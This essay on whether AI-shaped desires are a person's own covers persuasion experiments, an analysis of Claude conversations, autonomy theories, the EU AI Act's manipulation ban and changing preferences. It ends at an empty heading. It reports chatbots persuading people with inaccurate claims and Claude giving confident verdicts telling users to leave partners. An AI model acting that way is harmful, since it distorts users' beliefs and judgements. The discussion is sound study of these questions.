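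A donation is better evidence than a rating, although the money was a small sum that the researchers had just handed out. But it doesn't show that anyone's values changed. The researchers had told Claude to explain what donations achieve, and someone who already cares about children will give more if she learns that the money does more good than she thought.

In three other experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well several AI models, laypeople, canvassers and champion debaters could change opinions on British policy. The AI was more persuasive than every human group. Its advantage over the debaters disappeared when its replies had to be as short and slow as theirs, which suggests that much of the advantage came from the number of claims it could fit into a conversation. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. So when new "facts" change someone's mind,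 the change isn't necessarily the correction that full information would produce in Railton's theory.

In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of those who had discussed policy rated their attitudes, most of them about ten months after the conversation. The effect of talking with an AI had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9, and the effect of talking with a human from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could be zero. After about four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on a new donation decision. This is much stronger evidence about persistence than two weeks of ratings from 47 people, and it suggests that most of the effect of one conversation wears off. The result may be different for people who consult a chatbot every day, since they have the next conversation before the effect of the last one has faded.

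### What 1.5 million conversations can show

Experiments assign people to conversations they might never have sought. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examined ordinary use, analysing about 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

Anthropic defines values as lasting principles that guide a person's judgements across many situations, rather than passing preferences. It counts a value judgement as distorted when the judgement does not reflect the person's values. It gives the example of someone thinking of leaving a job who, after talking with Claude, begins to give more weight to titles and pay than to the creative fulfilment she actually values.

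A transcript seldom shows what a person values, so the researchers measured the potential for distortion instead. They had Claude Opus 4.5 rate how far each user left moral judgements to the chatbot. Occasionally asking for its opinion counted as mild, regularly using it to decide what was right as moderate, and systematically leaving moral judgement to it as severe. They found mild potential in about 1 in 70 conversations, moderate in about 1 in 210 and severe in about 1 in 2,100. At that last rate, 100 million conversations a day, a figure Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, would include about 48,000 conversations with severe potential.

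In the severe cases, Claude typically gave confident verdicts on people in the user's life, such as calling a partner toxic or manipulative and telling the user to leave. Users usually asked for these verdicts, often many times, and rarely disputed them. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that handing over a judgement doesn't necessarily distort it, since people also defer to doctors, parents and friends. The mild and moderate cases in particular must include many people who wanted a second opinion and then made up their own minds.

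The researchers also found signs that users' beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048% of conversations and their actions in 0.018%, such as when a user sent a message that Claude had drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me". They found no distorted value judgements, but they could detect one only if the user recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation. The more completely a chatbot changed someone's values, the less likely the researchers were to detect it, because she would judge the result by her new values and have no reason to complain.

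Users' ratings have the same weakness. In a separate sample of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average. Anthropic reports that approval fell below average when a value judgement or an action showed signs of actual distortion, which would make sense if regret was one of the signs. People who appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and so had nothing to regret, still gave favourable ratings.

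The data also lack a comparison group and any measure of what people valued before they opened the app. The researchers couldn't link conversations, so they couldn't follow someone who asked for one small verdict a week for a year. They also checked the automated ratings fairly loosely. Over 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but that standard would count a severe case labelled moderate as a success. The study gives a good idea of how often people ask Claude to judge for them, but it can't show how often their values change.

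### Many people, few advisers

Small changes in individuals matter more if they all go the same way. Suppose 48% of voters support a proposal, 52% oppose it, and chatbots change the minds of one in twenty voters they argue against. If they argue against supporters and opponents alike, 2.4% of the electorate switches to no and 2.6% to yes, so support rises only to 48.2% and the proposal fails. If they argue only for yes, support rises to 50.6% and the proposal passes. In both cases, at least 19 out of 20 voters keep their original view, so a survey of individuals would show no dramatic change.

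Voting can also help a group find the right answer to a question, and shared advice makes it less reliable for this purpose too. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters judge independently and each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large group is very likely to be right. With 1,001 such voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. If they all follow one adviser who is right 55% of the time, the majority is right only 55% of the time, because all the votes reflect a single judgement.

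When many buyers get the same advice, it can change which products are sold. Suppose 1,000 people a year buy armchairs from forty makers, on the advice of friends, magazines and shop assistants. Then 600 of them start asking the same chatbot, which tends to recommend the same three chairs. The makers of those chairs expand, and some of the others close. The makers infer from their sales that people want these chairs, much as a feed estimates Ana's tastes from the clips it has shown her. The next year's buyers, including those who have never used a chatbot, have fewer chairs they might discover they like.

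This affects theories that derive values from what people want. Even the version of Lewis's account that refers to all of humanity may be affected, because a few models have hundreds of millions of users. But people have long shared newspapers, schools and churches, and it isn't bad in itself for many people's views to change in the same direction. If everyone learns from the same chatbot that a medicine is safe, and it is, their vote on whether to fund it will be better informed.

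### How strong the evidence for homogenisation is

Chatbots would make people's values more alike only if the models leaned the same way, gave different users the same slant, and changed what those users care about for long enough to matter. The evidence for the first condition is fairly good. In *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models, and most scored left of centre. Developers have since replaced those models, and answers to a political test may not predict what a model says about everyday choices, such as how to spend an evening. Rozado also found that modest further training could move a model to a different political position, so a shared lean need not be permanent.

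Experiments have also found that people who write with AI produce more similar texts. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports this for writers in India and the United States. In another 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that short stories resembled one another more when their writers had received ideas from an AI. But people who write alike may still hold different values. Zhivar Sourati, Alireza Ziabari and Morteza Dehghani argue in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (2026) that language models also make people's reasoning more uniform. Their opinion paper interprets other people's findings and doesn't test whether a population's values have converged.

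A chatbot can also make people's views more alike without favouring either side. In Teng and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot pushed everybody towards the middle of the scale. Among the 26 people with ratings in both conditions, the gap between ratings of scenarios they had judged harshly and those they had judged mildly shrank from 4.3 points to 2.3 in two weeks, though some of that was probably regression to the mean. A chatbot that always supplied the considerations a user had left out might have a similar effect on millions of people, many of whom would call the chatbot balanced.

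Other tendencies have the opposite effect. The title of *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, an article on Brazilian politics, describes models that adapt to each user and create "personalized echo chambers". If people's chatbots behave this way, people who use the same model won't necessarily come to hold the same opinions. Flattery has the same effect on a smaller scale. If Ana forgets a friend's birthday and they each describe the resulting quarrel to the same flattering chatbot, both will probably become more certain that the other should apologise.

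## When a desire shaped by a machine is still a person's own

Even if researchers followed Ana for years and established that her app had caused her love of old furniture, that would not settle whether the desire should count as hers when she decides how to spend an evening. Her parents taught her to like spicy food, her schoolfriends shaped her taste in music, and advertisements probably influenced her choice of shoes, but nobody concludes that these desires belong to someone else.

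The economists John Kenneth Galbraith and Friedrich Hayek had a version of this argument. Galbraith claimed in *The Affluent Society* (1958) that if producers create the wants they satisfy, then satisfying those wants can't show that the production was worthwhile. Hayek replied in 1961 that people are born wanting little beyond food, shelter and sex, and learn nearly all their other wants from one another. Hardly anyone would want novels if nobody had ever written one, but that doesn't make the desire to read them unimportant.

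Hayek's reply defeats the simplest version of the authorship challenge, the claim that a desire isn't yours if something outside you caused it. If that were true, people would have almost no desires of their own. But the reply doesn't show that every way of causing a desire is harmless, since cults and brainwashers work from outside too. Anyone who thinks a machine's influence can remove a desire's authority has to name something the machine shares with the brainwasher but not with Ana's parents.

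### How a feed differs from a parent or an advertiser

The five obvious candidates for what sets a feed's influence apart from older kinds all have precedents. A feed targets individuals and adjusts continuously, as parents do with a child for eighteen years. Its workings are hard to see, but so are those of a culture, and few people can explain why the idea of eating a dog disgusts them. It serves a goal that isn't the user's, as a soap company's advertising does. A single system influences millions of people, as churches and broadcasters did long before anyone built a recommender.

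The combination of close adjustment to one person and indifference to how her life goes may be new, though. In the past, the people who knew Ana well enough to adjust to her mostly cared how her life went, and the companies that didn't care showed everybody the same advertisements. A feed ranked by watch time adjusts to Ana every evening to keep her watching, which has little to do with how her life goes. A friend who notices that she is tired suggests that she go to bed, while the app queues another clip if its data show that tired people keep watching. The goal seems to matter more than the technology, because a system that adjusted just as closely to what Ana was glad of a month later would be much less worrying.

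Targeting also makes an influence harder to discuss with other people. Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, considers what would happen if AI took over "nudging", steering people's choices without removing any options, as an employer does by enrolling staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Everyone who buys a sugary drink sees the same warning label, so buyers can complain about it to each other. Koralus argues that if AI systems nudge each person differently, people have no shared experience to object to, and a general notice saying their AI may contain nudges would help them about as little as a cookie banner does.

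Whether a desire is Ana's depends less on how many other people got theirs from the same source. Her love of chairs is no less hers because a million others acquired it the same way. But if her friends use the same app, she is less likely to meet somebody who would make her reconsider.

*When AI shapes our choices without us noticing*, a post about a paper in the journal *AI and Ethics*, describes an "autonomy paradox", in which constantly receiving personalised choices makes people feel more in control while the personalisation steers them. This may well happen, but the post presents the idea as coming from reading and everyday observation, not an experiment.

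These features give Ana reason to look more closely at what she has come to want. To know what to look for, she needs an account of what makes a desire her own.

### Wanting to want it

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that whether a desire is a person's own depends on how she regards it. Besides wanting another clip, Ana can have a second-order desire, such as wanting not to want one. Frankfurt was most interested in cases where someone wants a particular desire to move her to act. He imagined three drug addicts. The first hates his addiction and takes the drug against his own wishes, the second is delighted to be addicted, and the third, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires moves him to act.

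At midnight Ana is like the first addict, because she wants her desire for sleep to win and it doesn't. Her desire for another clip is therefore not fully her own by Frankfurt's test. But her preference for the workshop in June counts as her own even if the app produced it, because she is glad to have it. Frankfurt later wrote that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and that it makes no difference whether they are natural forces or someone's manipulative design.

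A remark in Frankfurt's 1971 paper, quoted in teaching notes from Pomona College, fits awkwardly with this. He says that someone can feel a lack of freedom even when his will matches his second-order volitions, if he realises that the match is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". Ana might feel this if she learned that the app had given her both the taste for chairs and her approval of it. Frankfurt could answer that the remark concerns freedom, not ownership. The desire the delighted addict acts on is still his, even though he isn't free to want anything else.

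### Learning where the desire came from

For John Christman, another American philosopher, a desire's history does matter. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, sets out the conditions from Christman's *The Politics of Persons* (2009), which concern the basic values and commitments that organise a person's life:

1. She can form effective intentions to act on the commitment.
2. She can reflect critically on it and on her other basic motives.
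3. We imagine her reflecting on it at length, in a variety of conditions, in the light of how she came to have it.
4. She would not then feel alienated from it, meaning that she would not find it impossible to fit into an acceptable story of her life.
5. Nothing distorts this reflection.

Christman thinks Frankfurt's requirement of wholehearted endorsement is too strict, so he requires instead that a person not be alienated from the desire or trait. A man may find his shyness tiresome without regarding it as something foreign that he has to get rid of.

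Suppose Ana learns from a leaked memo that the company tried several kinds of clip on people who were restless at night, and kept the furniture clips because they held people's attention longest. She may not mind, since chance also shaped other things she values: she met one of her closest friends only because a train was late. Or she may feel used, and think of the memo whenever she picks up sandpaper. Her preference for the workshop is her own in the first case but not in the second, even though the desire and its history are the same. Christman can accept this, because on his view autonomy depends on how a person's commitments fit into her life as she understands it.

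Quante objects that most people's reactions lie between wholehearted endorsement and deep alienation. If Ana were mildly uneasy about the memo, the test would give no clear answer. The test excludes almost nothing if only deep alienation counts against a commitment, but if mild unease is enough, it is as demanding as the test Christman wanted to replace. Quante would rather presume that people are autonomous until somebody raises a challenge. On this approach, an app's influence on Ana would probably not be enough of a challenge by itself, but the memo might be.

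### Adapting to what is left

The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster named *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable in which a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. People often stop wanting what they can't have without noticing the process, and Elster thought that satisfying these adaptive preferences does little to justify the arrangements that produced them. He distinguished them from preferences that people form by deliberately training themselves to want less, as a Stoic might, or by learning from experience. If Ana tries both the workshop and the dinners and still prefers the workshop when every dinner is open to her, she has probably learned something about herself, but if she goes back to the dinners as soon as the invitations resume, she had adapted to not being invited.

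On Elster's account, whether Ana's preference is adaptive depends on what happened to her options. If her friends kept inviting her and she lost interest, it isn't adaptive, however much the app influenced her. But if her friends stopped inviting her because they were absorbed in their own feeds, and she then decided that dinners had always been tedious, her preference is adaptive, like the fox's.

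Nussbaum agrees that adaptation can make preferences a poor guide, but she cares less about how it happens. Children who want to fly like birds give up the idea when they learn they can't, without being harmed. In *Women and Human Development*, she contrasts such cases with Jayamma, who for years carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for less pay than the men, with no prospect of promotion, and accepted this as how things were. Nussbaum objects because Jayamma lacked some of the capabilities that Nussbaum lists as central. Ana keeps her central capabilities as long as she can still see her friends.

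Serene Khader argues in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that preferences like Jayamma's can still be a person's own. A woman who eats last may understand her situation clearly and may be giving up her own dinner for peace in the house or for her children's future. Treating her as someone without a will of her own is insulting and often false. Khader still considers some adaptive preferences harmful, but she defines them without reference to autonomy. Such a preference conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, arose in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and would probably change if she thought it over in better conditions. Khader also wants outsiders to decide whether a preference is harmful together with the person who holds it.

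Her correction also applies to critics of feeds. If Ana's nights on the app are ruining her health, that is a reason to help her and perhaps to change the app, but it doesn't mean she has lost the ability to run her own life.

### Influence that people can't see

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum focus on the person or company doing the influencing. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), they define manipulation as intentionally influencing someone in a hidden way by exploiting weaknesses in how they make decisions. Brown describes one of their examples. According to a leaked strategy document, Facebook could work out when young people felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". An advertiser could use this to reach a teenager when she felt worst about herself, and she wouldn't know why the advertisement had appeared then.

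Ana's app would satisfy the definition if its designers had noticed that people find it harder to stop watching after eleven and had secretly built the late-night feed around that. If the system learned the pattern from watch times and nobody at the company knew, it wouldn't, because nobody intended to manipulate her. The philosopher Michael Klenk proposes dropping both requirements, intention and secrecy. He calls an influence manipulative when the influencer doesn't care whether the influence reveals any reasons to the person. A feed trained only to hold attention fits this description well. The drawback is that many jingles and shop windows fit it too.

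Another advantage of Klenk's version is that it covers influence that is open but works without giving anyone a reason. Telling people that a writing assistant was biased didn't reduce its effect on their attitudes, so secrecy isn't the whole problem.

These accounts give different verdicts on Ana's two desires.

| Test | Another clip at midnight | The workshop in June |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: does she endorse it? | Not fully her own | Her own |
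| Christman: would she be alienated from it on learning its history? | Probably, if she repudiates it | Depends on how she would take the memo |
| Elster: did it form because other options closed? | No | Only if the invitations stopped first |
| Nussbaum and Khader: does it go with losing something basic? | Possibly, if she rarely sleeps | No, if she can still see her friends |
| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum: did someone exploit her covertly? | Yes, if the designers targeted tiredness | Yes, if the designers targeted restlessness |

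By Frankfurt's test, Ana's preference for the workshop is her own even if the company manipulated her into it. Similarly, a man whose friends trick him into a blind date may complain about the trick and still love the woman he met. The charge of manipulation concerns the company's conduct, and an adaptive preference may be evidence that a person deserves better options. Only Frankfurt and Christman directly address whether a desire has authority because it is the person's own, and both rely on the person's reflection.

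### When the standards have changed too

Suppose that, along with the chairs, the app has shown Ana hundreds of clips of people saying that an evening is wasted unless you have something to show for it. By June, she judges her evenings this way. She thinks carefully about her desire to spend time in the workshop, finds that she has a sanded chair to show for her time there, and approves of the desire. The app has influenced both the desire and the standard she judges it by.

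This is a modern version of a problem that Gary Watson raised for Frankfurt in 1975. Watson pointed out that second-order desires are also desires, so it isn't clear why they should have special authority over the others.

1. On an endorsement test, a desire is a person's own if she approves of it on reflection.
2. She reflects by using standards, such as a view of what makes an evening worthwhile.
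3. A system can shape these standards as well as the desire.
4. If it has done so, her approval may be one more effect of the system, and can't certify that the desire is her own.
5. She can examine the standards too, but only by using further standards, which the system may also have shaped.

So a person's endorsement of a desire isn't enough to show that the desire is their own. More information doesn't solve the problem, for the same reason that ideal-adviser theories can't correct a change in someone's basic values.

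The argument is sound, but it shows only that Ana's approval doesn't *prove* that the desire is hers, and the desire could still be hers. It also applies to her parents as much as to the app, since they shaped her standards long before any company did. If it discredited her love of chairs, it would discredit her love of her friends as well. The third premise is a claim about what could happen, and experiments on feeds and chatbots haven't shown that any current system has changed somebody's standards so thoroughly.

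The argument does imply that users' satisfaction isn't enough to show that their desires are their own. A company therefore can't answer the authorship challenge by pointing out that its users, when asked to reflect, say they are happy with what they have come to want.

### Where the regress might stop

Frankfurt thought a person could end the regress by making up her mind. He compared this to checking a sum. Someone who adds a column of figures twice and gets the same answer can reasonably stop, because she is confident that a third check would agree. According to Quante, Frankfurt meant his strict language about wholeheartedness to answer the regress, not to describe how people ordinarily exercise autonomy. The comparison helps with Ana's indecision but less with the app, because a person who rechecks a sum on a faulty calculator will keep getting the same wrong answer.

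Alfred Mele concludes in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) that whether a desire is someone's own depends on more than the present state of their mind. He imagines a lecturer who has come to value philosophy above everything else and works very long hours. The dean wants one of her colleagues to be equally productive and hires brainwashers to implant the same values in that colleague overnight, without her knowledge. The colleague wakes up, reflects on her new life and endorses it. The two women now have the same values and would pass the same tests of reflection, but Mele holds that only the first is autonomous in living by them. The brainwashers bypassed the second woman's capacities for controlling her mental life, she can't in practice get rid of the values, and she didn't arrange the brainwashing herself.

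Mele's conditions avoid the regress because they concern the process, not the victim's approval. They also explain why parents differ from brainwashers, at least early on, since a small child has few of the capacities that brainwashing bypasses and acquires them partly through her upbringing. But under these conditions, most of what a feed does is compatible with autonomy. Ana watched the clips, could have found them dull, and can stop going to the workshop if she tires of it. The stronger case against the app would be that it removed her friends' news, which she couldn't evaluate because she never saw it. Gradual change is harder to classify under these conditions. If implanting a value overnight takes away autonomy, doing it over six months doesn't obviously preserve it, unless Ana could have noticed and resisted along the way.

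Christman's historical condition is more vulnerable to the regress than Mele's, since it depends on how Ana would react to the history, and the app may have affected that reaction too. His fifth condition is meant to help by excluding distorted reflection. It works well for exhaustion, since Ana's verdict doesn't count for much if she can only think about the app at one in the morning. But he has to say which influences distort. If every influence on her standards does, nobody has ever reflected properly. If only things like exhaustion, fear and missing information do, Ana passes even if the app has thoroughly reshaped her.

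Philosophers who hold relational views of autonomy look for a check outside the person. Andrea Westlund argues that someone governs herself only if she is ready to answer for her commitments when other people question them. When Bea asks why Ana has missed three dinners, an autonomous Ana doesn't have to give in, but she must take the question seriously and respond to it. This improves on private reflection because Bea doesn't use the app and may ask something Ana would never think of. It works less well if everyone who might question Ana has the same feed. Answerability can also be too demanding, since a shy person's love of gardening may still be her own even if she can't defend it to a clever cousin.

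A desire could also count as Ana's own, whoever gave it to her, as long as she is now free to examine it, meet people who live differently, try something else and give the desire up. This standard applies equally to desires shaped by parents and by machines. Ana can test her desire by leaving the phone with Bea for a month and accepting every invitation. If she still prefers the workshop, her preference has survived a month that might have changed it.

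The obvious weakness of relying on freedom to revise is that a system could preserve that freedom while making sure nobody wants to use it. In the earlier example of a feed that screens out anything in praise of solitude for ten years, Ana is free to reconsider her friendships, but nothing ever prompts her to. Freedom to revise therefore has to include some exposure to alternatives. How much is a matter of judgement, and a month without her phone wouldn't be enough to reveal a standard that she still applied at Bea's house.

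Despite this weakness, combining freedom to revise with Quante's presumption seems the most workable of these replies. It lets Ana treat her love of chairs as her own without first finding a self that nothing has shaped. She would have reason for doubt if the app had hidden the alternatives, made them hard to try, or left her unable to take criticism seriously. If it did none of these, she has grounds for confidence that the desire is hers, though she can't be certain.

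### Feeds that frustrate users and feeds that teach them something

Brown applies Frankfurt's idea to recommender systems. He describes authenticity as having several dimensions, and someone can do well on one and badly on another. One is acting on the desires you endorse. His example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and really wants to paint. Another is self-understanding, which the lawyer needs because she can't act on her deeper desire until she recognises it. Brown thinks feeds do badly on the first dimension by design, since they rely on clicks and viewing time, which reveal little about what users want to want.

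Brown is more hopeful about self-understanding. He describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and playlists with lesbian or bisexual themes. The recommendations raised a question that she could answer for herself. Brown uses her case to reply to Casey Doyle, who argues that people give up responsibility for making up their own minds when they rely on an algorithm to identify their feelings. Doyle's example is a wristband that detects anger in its wearer's voice. Brown agrees that it would be odd to announce that you are angry just because the band detected anger, but House didn't conclude that she was bisexual just because of what the algorithms recommended.

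The danger is that people may misread their feeds. Brown imagines Farah, who regards herself as a progressive Muslim and notices that her feed is full of posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. The system recommends them because of the part of London she lives in, but she infers that she must behave like a conservative Muslim. She distances herself from her conservative relatives to overcome a tendency she never had.

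He therefore wants recommenders to explain their suggestions in more detail than "users like you enjoyed this". Farah needs to know whether "like you" means people who click on similar things or people who live nearby. He also wants users to have more control, through surveys, a choice between feeds curated by independent organisations, or a recommender they can talk to. He concedes that people seldom use the controls platforms offer now, but thinks more ambitious ones might do better. Too much control could also hinder self-discovery, since House would probably never have asked for the playlists. He would have the system point out the pattern and ask whether the user wants more of it.

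Brown's hopeful cases are most convincing when the desire existed before the feed. If Ana notices how many chairs she sees and concludes that she must be a craftsperson at heart, her conclusion may reflect her own interests or just six months of recommendations. An explanation that mentions only her behaviour ("you often watch restoration videos") would add to the confusion by leaving out the app's influence on that behaviour. She would also need to know what the app had shown her first, and how she had responded to it compared with other things.

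### Asking questions instead of nudging

Koralus's proposal is meant for AI systems that give advice. He thinks modern life presents people with more decisions than they can handle alone, but if they let an AI system frame those decisions, its priorities may replace their own. He calls this danger a kind of "autocomplete for life". People also discover part of what they value by making decisions, so a system that frames most of their decisions could shape the criteria they use for later ones, including whether to keep using the system.

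Koralus's alternative is an AI that behaves like a good philosophy tutor. The tutor makes sure that a student has faced the main questions about a subject, then leaves her to answer them, even if she ends up disagreeing with him. The aim is "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for a question. A judgement is in equilibrium if the person would keep it, by her own standards, no matter which questions she considered from an appropriate range.

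He illustrates this with a man ordering dinner in a hurry. Left to himself, the man would choose fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and he would choose the same if he stopped to think about his health and the delivery time. But the app displays a large sign about today's most popular dish, and he orders that for fear of missing out. Nobody has lied to him or removed an option, but he would change his mind if asked a few sensible questions. The same check is useful for Ana. She would probably stop wanting another clip at midnight if she were asked how she will feel tomorrow, but she might still prefer the workshop after a whole afternoon of questions.

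This is a better model for an adviser than flattery or nudging, but questions can still do harm. The chatbot in Teng and colleagues' experiment had instructions to change people's moral judgements by asking questions. Koralus recognises the problem and replies that the system must aim at the truth and support the user's search for it. That describes a good tutor, but Ana would still need a way to recognise one. Someone also has to decide which questions are appropriate, and a system that always asked about productivity and never about friendship could greatly change what she wants without asserting anything. Koralus would leave the choice of questions to communities that users join, and let users own and configure their systems and choose among competing ones. This would at least prevent one company from setting the questions for everybody. It wouldn't stop the regress, because what counts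 as an equilibrium for Ana still depends on the standards she has.

### What European law forbids

The European Union has turned one part of this debate into law. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since 2 February 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists the conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
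2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.
5. There is a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm.

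The fifth condition comes from the European Commission's guidelines, which analyse it separately from the other four. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

The ban is broader than Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition because it can apply when the provider never intended to manipulate anyone, and when people know about a technique but can't resist it. *EU Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* also expects companies that offer general-purpose chatbots to build in safeguards against manipulation that is likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines say that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, partly because the penalties are so severe.

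Most slow preference shaping doesn't meet the harm condition. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the guidelines recognise physical, psychological, and financial or economic harm, and judge its significance by factors such as severity, duration, reversibility and cumulative effects. An app that drove users to self-harm or cost them their savings could qualify, but Ana has only lost some sleep and missed a few dinners. A change in what she values isn't a category of harm. The guidelines do say that the ban on subliminal techniques covers influence on how people form values and opinions, but the other conditions still have to hold.

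The third condition also fits poorly with a taste that took six months to form. When Ana books the workshop in June, she knows what it costs and what she is giving up, so nothing has impaired that decision, although the desire behind it has changed. The causal link would be hard to establish too, because researchers struggle to separate the effect of a feed from everything else in a person's life. Lawful persuasion falls outside the ban, and Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* gives personalised recommendations based on transparent algorithms as an example.

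Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act bans the exploitation of vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, which doesn't include being tired at midnight. Other EU laws cover some of what it leaves out. The Digital Services Act, for example, prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, even when the harm isn't significant enough for the AI Act's ban to apply.

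A high threshold makes sense because a ban on every system that changes what people want would also cover language tutors, exercise apps and most advertising, and would require officials to decide which of Ana's desires were really hers. But the threshold in the guidelines is a material and significant effect on each individual, so a chatbot that slightly changed what ten million people cared about would probably be legal, even if the combined effect were large enough to decide an election.

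## Which preferences should count when a person changes

Suppose Ana's June preference for the workshop passes every test of whether it is her own. Her January preference for dinners with friends would have passed the same tests, so they can't settle which preference should guide her or a system that acts for her. In January she would have disliked her June evenings, and in June she finds the January ones rather empty. Anyone who derives Ana's values from her preferences therefore gets opposite answers in January and June, and those answers are incoherent even though Ana isn't confused in either month.

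A system that serves someone for years has to decide which of their preferences to follow when those preferences change. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard this and help her order fast food. The assistant can't follow either instruction without overruling the other.

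### Desires that have gone and desires still to come

Most people think it prudent to give weight to desires they don't have yet. A woman of twenty-five, for example, saves for a pension she has no use for now. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit asks why past desires shouldn't get the same treatment. He imagines that as a young man he wanted above all to be a poet, and that this desire didn't depend on his continuing to have it. He has since lost the desire, and hardly anyone thinks he must now write poems for his younger self's sake. But if a desire can lose its force because it is past, it is less obvious why people must give full weight to future desires.

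Some of these conflicts are only apparent, because many desires apply only if the person still has them when the time comes. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises usually wants this only if she will still feel like swimming then. If Ana's January wish for dinners was like this, acting on her June preference does not override it. But it does if she wanted to be a person who turns up for her friends whether or not she feels like it.

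Desires that rest on ideals are the hardest to reconcile. Parfit discusses Thomas Nagel's example of someone who now values spontaneity and risk but may value security and status in twenty years. If he thinks the later values are worse, he can refuse to plan for them, just as people refuse to honour ideals they have given up. When he is older, he can dismiss his earlier values in the same way.

In another of Parfit's examples, a young Russian nobleman expects to inherit large estates and means to give the land to the peasants. He signs a document that will do this automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, because if he loses his ideals, he wants her to think of him as no longer existing. In middle age he asks for her consent to revoke it. Parfit finds it plausible for her to think that the older man can't release her from a promise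 she made to the younger one.

Alice's assistant is in much the same position as the wife. But our sympathy for the young Russian depends partly on what he wanted. If he had been cruel in his youth and grown kind, few people would want his wife to hold him to his earlier plans. So the example doesn't show that earlier selves have priority simply because they came first.

### Choosing to become someone else

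The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences teach people what they could not have learned in any other way and also change what they care about. In her imaginary example, you are offered the chance to become a vampire. All your friends have accepted and say they love it, but they now judge it with a vampire's tastes. Her main real example is having a first child.

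The usual advice is to estimate how good each outcome would be for you and choose the best. Paul thinks people can't do this for transformative choices, such as becoming a parent, because they can't imagine what living with the outcome would be like and because the choice will change how they judge it. She suggests asking instead whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become. Critics reply that prospective parents can consult evidence, such as surveys of other parents. Paul accepts this, but she thinks that someone who relied on such evidence alone would be setting aside her own perspective on her life.

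Ana never had this kind of choice, because nobody asked her in January whether she wanted to find out what it is like to prefer chairs to dinners. That gives her some grounds for complaint, though it doesn't make the June preference worse than the January one. A system that could foresee such a change could at least ask the person first.

### A weighted vote among one's selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew treats a changing person's choice as a group decision among her past, present and future selves. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposes that each self score the options and that the person choose by a weighted average of the scores. He thinks rationality allows more than one set of weights, but he argues that past selves deserve some weight when the present self benefits from sacrifices they made.

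We can try this with the scores from the comparison between Ana and her twin. A third option is an evening class in furniture restoration that Ana attends with two friends. It offers 6 units of company and 5 of craft.

| Evening | January Ana's score | June Ana's score | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner with friends | 5.9 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| Workshop alone | 3.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Class with two friends | 5.7 | 5.3 | 5.5 |

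If only the first two options exist, the Ana with more than half the weight gets her first choice, so the weights alone decide the result. If the class is also available, it comes out best as long as January Ana has between about 8% and 92% of the weight, so the exact weights hardly matter. Pettigrew's method is therefore most useful when someone can find a compromise that neither self would have ranked first.

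The method assumes that a point means the same to both Anas. If June Ana felt everything twice as strongly, her scores would double, and at equal weights the workshop would beat the dinner by 7.25 to 6.05. A machine could exploit this by making her later wants more intense. It could also change her early and keep her changed, so that if every year of her life counted equally, nearly all the preferences counted would be ones the machine had shaped. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds that dividing a person into time-slices ignores the practical unity that makes her one person. Ana, for example, has to keep promises and pay rent as a single agent.

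### Growing into a value

Agnes Callard of the University of Chicago thinks people seldom become someone new through a single choice. In *Aspiration* (2018), she describes a student who takes a music appreciation class. The student doesn't love classical music yet, but she suspects it has more value than she can hear, and she wants to learn to hear it. Callard calls the student's reasons proleptic, meaning that they anticipate a value she only partly grasps. The later self has authority in such cases because the earlier self was trying to become that person and judged her progress by that standard.

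Ana wasn't trying to love craft in January, but she might have been by March, if she had booked a bench, sanded badly and wanted to see what the restorers in the clips could see. On Callard's account, June Ana would have some authority over March Ana, who was working towards becoming her, but not over January Ana. The account explains why a slow change that someone works for seems different from one that happens to her. It doesn't show that the goal was worth reaching, since a recruit to a cult may also work hard to see what its elders see.

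### Eight rules for an assistant

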